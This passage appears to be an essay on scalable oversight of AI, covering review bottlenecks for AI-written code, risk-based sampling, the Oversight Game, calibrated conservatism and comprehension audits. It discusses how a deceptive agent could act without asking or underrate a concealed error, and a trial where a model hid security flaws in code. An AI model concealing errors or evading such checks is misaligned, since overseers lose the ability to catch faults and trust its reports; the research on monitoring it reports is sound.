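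In his October 2025 talk, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Irving treats this as an open question about the kind of world we are in. We could be in "Adversaria", where alignment is a security problem with an adversary to defeat, or in "Basinland", where it is a search for regions in which training naturally leads to good behaviour. Engels and colleagues assume an adversary at each step of their games. If models instead tend to correct one another, multiplying the chances of failure would be too pessimistic.

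Evan Hubinger of Anthropic also thinks the hard part has yet to come, but he is more specific about how to prepare for it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he writes that overseeing a smarter system is difficult because there is no way to obtain ground truth. He considered the models of that time well aligned on the whole and thought that people could still understand their work by reviewing it directly. Their good behaviour was therefore weak evidence of how models would behave when people could not review their work.

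Hubinger calls the eventual task "one-shotting" alignment. A developer would have to be confident in a training procedure before using it, because nobody could reliably tell afterwards whether it had worked. He expects the best evidence to come from rehearsals on models that researchers have deliberately given flaws. He also puts more hope in examining a model's internal workings than in testing its behaviour. A more capable model may be better at behaving well during a test, but he sees no clear reason why it should be better at not thinking about the test.

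### Who supplies the missing methods

One answer is that AI models will check the last model. Paul Christiano, who helped develop both RLHF and iterated amplification, discussed this with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026. According to the summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he does not give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they rapidly improve one another.

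Hubinger supports using models as alignment researchers but gives several reasons for people to keep working on the hard problems themselves. Models may still need a lot of human help with those problems. People also have to align the automated researcher first, which may require solving some of the same problems. Unless they do such research themselves, they won't know what to ask the automated researcher to do or whether it is doing it well. And a company racing others may run out of time if it leaves everything to the end. The TASTE results make his point about judging the research more pressing, although they concern proposals, which may be harder to judge than finished work.

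Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of superintelligence for many years, expects aligning a superintelligence to be beyond the reach of "current human institutions or their close neighbors". He said this in a debate with Irving on scalable oversight at a conference in August 2026, published in gustaf (2026), *Transcript*. Irving signalled strong disagreement with a hand gesture. Yudkowsky doubts that present institutions could find a method and apply it correctly, but his statement does not rule out that one exists.

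The disagreement affects what counts as a useful chain. Irving thinks even partial evidence that one procedure fails and another works could steer developers towards a safer one. If Yudkowsky is right, better steps will not be enough, because the organisations assembling the chain are not competent to do so. In *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) state that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. They think a sufficiently forceful policy response could still prevent this.

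There is more agreement about timing. Irving expects superintelligence within two or three years and told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow down had already passed. He thinks an agreement among fewer than ten people, including company heads and national leaders, might be enough to slow development. Christiano sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He puts the risk of AI systems taking over in that time closer to 10% than to 1%. He wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. He fears that otherwise, if a company slowed down because its models were becoming dangerous, someone who would not slow down could steal them.

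### What an outside evaluator can add

If neither models nor their developers can reliably judge the last model, an independent organisation can at least examine the developer's reasons for trusting it. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment.

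METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would have revealed a higher risk. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

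In a chain of supervisors, we need enough evidence to trust each model to oversee a more capable one. If a model is safe because it cannot do much harm, its low risk does not show that it can be trusted in that role, and is little evidence about the risk from the next model. The argument for safety would have to change as capabilities grew, even if nothing visible had gone wrong.

METR could identify these weaknesses because it had evidence the public lacked and had no product to release. Neither advantage helps its staff judge work that is beyond their ability. They would need help from models to do that, and they would have to decide which of those models to trust.

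## When checking is slower than the model's output

A model can produce more work than people have time to check long before the work becomes too difficult for them to check. Suppose a model makes 1,000 changes to a company's software every day, and one of them contains a serious error. The company's programmers would recognise any error they saw, but they have time to review only 50 changes, which they pick at random. Their chance of catching that day's error is 50/1,000, or 5%. On average, they catch their first error on day 20, after missing 19 others. There is about a one in ten chance (0.95⁴⁵) that they catch nothing in the first 45 days.

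If the model doubles both its output and its errors, the average wait is still 20 days, but 39 errors get through in that time. If the company required programmers to review every change before it takes effect, the queue would grow by 950 changes a day and hold 380 days of work after 20 days.

Anthropic's stock market filing of October 2026 illustrates how fast output can grow. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, average daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. An engineer who spent as much time reading code as in 2024 would have about 2% as long for each line. The filing does not define a "contribution" or show how much of the code went into use without human changes.

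In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the typical engineer's output at 8 times the 2024 level. Some of the increase from 8 to 45 may come from comparing a typical engineer with an average, which a few heavy users of agents can raise. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate productivity. But a reviewer still has to read those lines, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude.

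### How much people review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares changes written by agents and by people in the same software projects. About 71% of the agents' changes had a recorded review, slightly more than for people's changes. But 58% of those reviews involved only agents, so people commented on about 30% of the agents' changes. Around a quarter of the people's comments were commands to an agent. Some people may also have read changes without commenting.

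Among projects that used agents, the share that accepted all of the agents' changes without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026).

Reviews seem to be getting less thorough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examines AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024, but they reviewed less than 30% of the changes from accounts that submit them in bulk, down from about 50%. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early 2024 rate on changes with no sign of AI use, and to 36% on changes with signs of it. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. The same number of comments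 on 2.8 times as much code would have brought the rate down to about 35%. Better code could also explain some of the decline.

AI-written code can also take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. If every round takes the same amount of time, programmers who could review 50 human-written changes a day could review about 45 AI-written ones.

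Automated critics can read all of a model's output. Anthropic uses one to check every proposed code change, and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. If a critic caught a third of the errors in the example, two errors would still get past it every three days, and the programmers would see only 5% of those.

### Reviewing the riskiest changes first

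Programmers can do better than random sampling if they know where errors are likely or would do the most harm. *Agentic Code Review* (2026) argues that how much review a change needs depends almost entirely on its "blast radius", or how much damage it could do. If the programmers review the 50 changes that look riskiest, and these include the faulty one 60% of the time, the average time to catch a faulty change falls from 20 days to less than two.

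Reviewing only the changes that look riskiest will never catch a kind of error that always looks safe, whereas random sampling would catch it 5% of the time. The programmers could instead review the 40 riskiest changes and pick the other 10 at random from the remaining 960. If one error that looks safe occurs every day, they will find one after 96 days on average. That is slow, but finding it would show them that their idea of risk is wrong.

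Many projects already decide informally which changes to review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that, in the projects it examines that accept some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests were accepted without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. A change that weakens a test can hide errors in everything the test was supposed to check, though it may look harmless because customers never run tests.

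A company can use simple rules to decide which changes to review first, such as those that affect payments or passwords. It could also ask the strong model to rate the risk of its own changes, which might reveal risks that no rule covers. But the model would give a low rating to a change containing an error it didn't recognise, and a model that was concealing an error would have a reason to do the same.

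### Agents that ask before they act

If an agent stops to ask about risky steps, its supervisor can review them before they take effect. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model this as a game between an agent and a person. At each step the agent either acts or asks, while the person either trusts it or checks. The person can replace the step or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the person checks.

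In the main version, both players get the same reward, which subtracts a large penalty for an unsafe action and a small cost each for asking and checking. In one experiment the penalty was 50 and the costs were 0.1 each. If a check always prevents harm, then at a single step it is worth asking and checking when

p × 50 > 0.1 + 0.1

where p is the probability that the step is unsafe. That means whenever p is above 0.4%. In the example, a change has on average a 0.1% chance of containing a serious error, so an agent that couldn't tell changes apart would never ask. It would have to recognise changes that are more than four times as risky as average.

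Overman and Bayati prove that, if the two players can avoid every unsafe action, there is a way to do so with the least possible oversight, and neither player can safely reduce that oversight alone. They also prove a more general result for Markov potential games, in which a single shared function measures what either player gains by changing its own behaviour. If the agent gains by acting instead of asking at some step, the person does not lose by it, provided that being asked more often does not in itself benefit the person. To use the shared reward, somebody also has to specify, for every situation, which actions are unsafe. A supervisor who is only slower than the model might manage this, but one who is also less capable might not.

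The researchers tested the idea with two versions of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one acting as the agent and the other as the person. The tasks included giving guests access to a smart lock when the request left some details unclear. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones.

At those rates, an agent in the example would be useful if risky changes were rare. If 10 of the 1,000 changes were risky, including the faulty one, it would ask about nearly all 10 and roughly 39 safe ones. The programmers could barely keep up. If 100 were risky, it would ask about 135 or so changes, and the programmers would have to choose which requests to read.

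The test rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers had marked the risky steps in advance and trained the agent on rewards that reflected them, and no real person took part. A payroll model that is confident an overnight shift counts as two days would not ask a person to check. Overman and Bayati designed the game for cooperative agents, and a deceptive agent could act without asking. The company can block steps that people can list beforehand, such as sending wages to the bank, until someone approves them, regardless of the agent's risk estimate.

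### Adjusting caution after each error

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by the same two researchers, uses weaker models to estimate the risk. The agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. The weaker models, called overseers, score the same actions. A program then compares their scores with those they gave a cautious default, such as doing nothing, and picks the action with the highest value of

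U − λ · Δ

Here U is the agent's rating, Δ is the total difference between the overseers' scores for the action and for the default, and λ is the level of caution. After each action, the program updates λ:

new λ = λ + η · (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not, α is the highest acceptable rate of harm, and η sets how fast λ changes. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, each harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to offset one harmful one.

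In the long run, the average rate of harm cannot exceed α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof requires that the default is harmless, that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the default, and that the program learns whether each action did harm.

In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each of 300 programming tasks. In about half the tasks, it had instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough solution. The least thorough solution was the default. Ten runs of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, served as overseers, and each saw the proposed solution and four random files.

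| Setting | Flawed solutions accepted | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to its targets, but with a target of 5% it solved only half as many tasks as the agent did without oversight. The method was not much better than always using the default.

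The guarantee would be hard to apply to the 1,000 daily changes, because the programmers find only 5% of the errors. If the program counted every unreviewed change as harmless, it would become less cautious than it should be, and a target of 0.1%, or one error a day, could allow a true rate of 2%, or 20 errors a day.

Delay matters less over time, but the improvement can be slow. If the program learns about each error up to D actions late, the limit on the average rate of harm rises by D divided by the number of actions so far. At 1,000 actions a day, learning about errors a day late still raises the limit by one percentage point, or 10 errors a day, after 100 days. If errors surface after 20 days, the increase takes 2,000 days to fall to that level. Overman and Bayati also consider the method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, since a low average rate does not rule out a single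 disastrous action.

### Testing whether people still understand the work

Reviewing individual changes does not show that anyone understands the whole system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also cites randomised experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library were worse at understanding, reading and debugging code than those who did not, and were not significantly faster on average.

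The paper proposes that independent auditors regularly pick a piece of research or engineering, which may consist of hundreds of changes, and study it. The auditors then call in the people responsible, at short notice, for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The staff have to explain the work's design, how the code behaves and why they made the main decisions, and show that they examined the results properly. They may use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. No one person has to know everything, but someone has to be able to answer questions on each important point. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because researchers often don't know.

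If the team fails, the company pauses every release that depends on the work until the team shows it has filled the gap. A department that fails repeatedly would lose its permission to release anything and would have to withdraw earlier releases.

Random audits can quickly reveal a widespread loss of understanding. If staff would fail on a quarter of all projects, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If they would fail on 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. An audit is much less likely to uncover one faulty change among 1,000, and people can understand a program well and still overlook a bug in it. In the example, the audits could reveal that the programmers no longer know the software well enough to recognise errors in the 50 changes they review.

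No leading developer has tried these audits, and the grading standards are still rough. Staff might cram for the meeting, and outside auditors who depend on a company for access or income might hesitate to fail it. If models began to produce work that no person could understand, the audits would become harder to pass, and the company would have to stop or give up the requirement.

### What slowing the model would cost and buy

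Random review, comprehension audits and calibrated conservatism do not depend on the strong model's estimate of risk, although calibrated conservatism does use the model's rating of how useful an action is. Risk-based review depends on the model's risk estimate only if the model does the ranking. Letting an agent decide when to ask its supervisor depends entirely on that estimate.

Slowing the model requires no estimate of risk. If the model in the example made only 50 changes a day, the programmers could review each one before it took effect. The model would make one serious error every 20 days, and the programmers would catch it, but the company would give up 95% of the model's output.

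A smaller reduction in output also helps. At 500 changes a day, an error occurs every other day on average and the programmers see a tenth of the errors, so 0.45 errors a day get through instead of 0.95. Doubling the number of programmers while keeping the output at 1,000 would only lower the figure to 0.90. But nearly all the benefit of slowing comes from making fewer changes, since any one change is almost as likely as before to contain an error that nobody catches.

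Some software projects already limit the contributions they accept. In *the final bottleneck*, the programmer Armin Ronacher describes one, Pi, that automatically closes proposed changes unless they come from trusted people, and sometimes stops taking contributions altogether. A project under no competitive pressure can do this with little downside.

An AI company that slows down to check its model's output also risks falling behind its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as a statement that Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. Yet in June the company said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development to let "societal structures and alignment research" keep up (quoted in Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself.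 Critics aren’t convinced*).

The programmers in the example only need more time to read the changes. When no person can judge the work, slowing down helps only if researchers use the extra time to develop a method of supervision that works.
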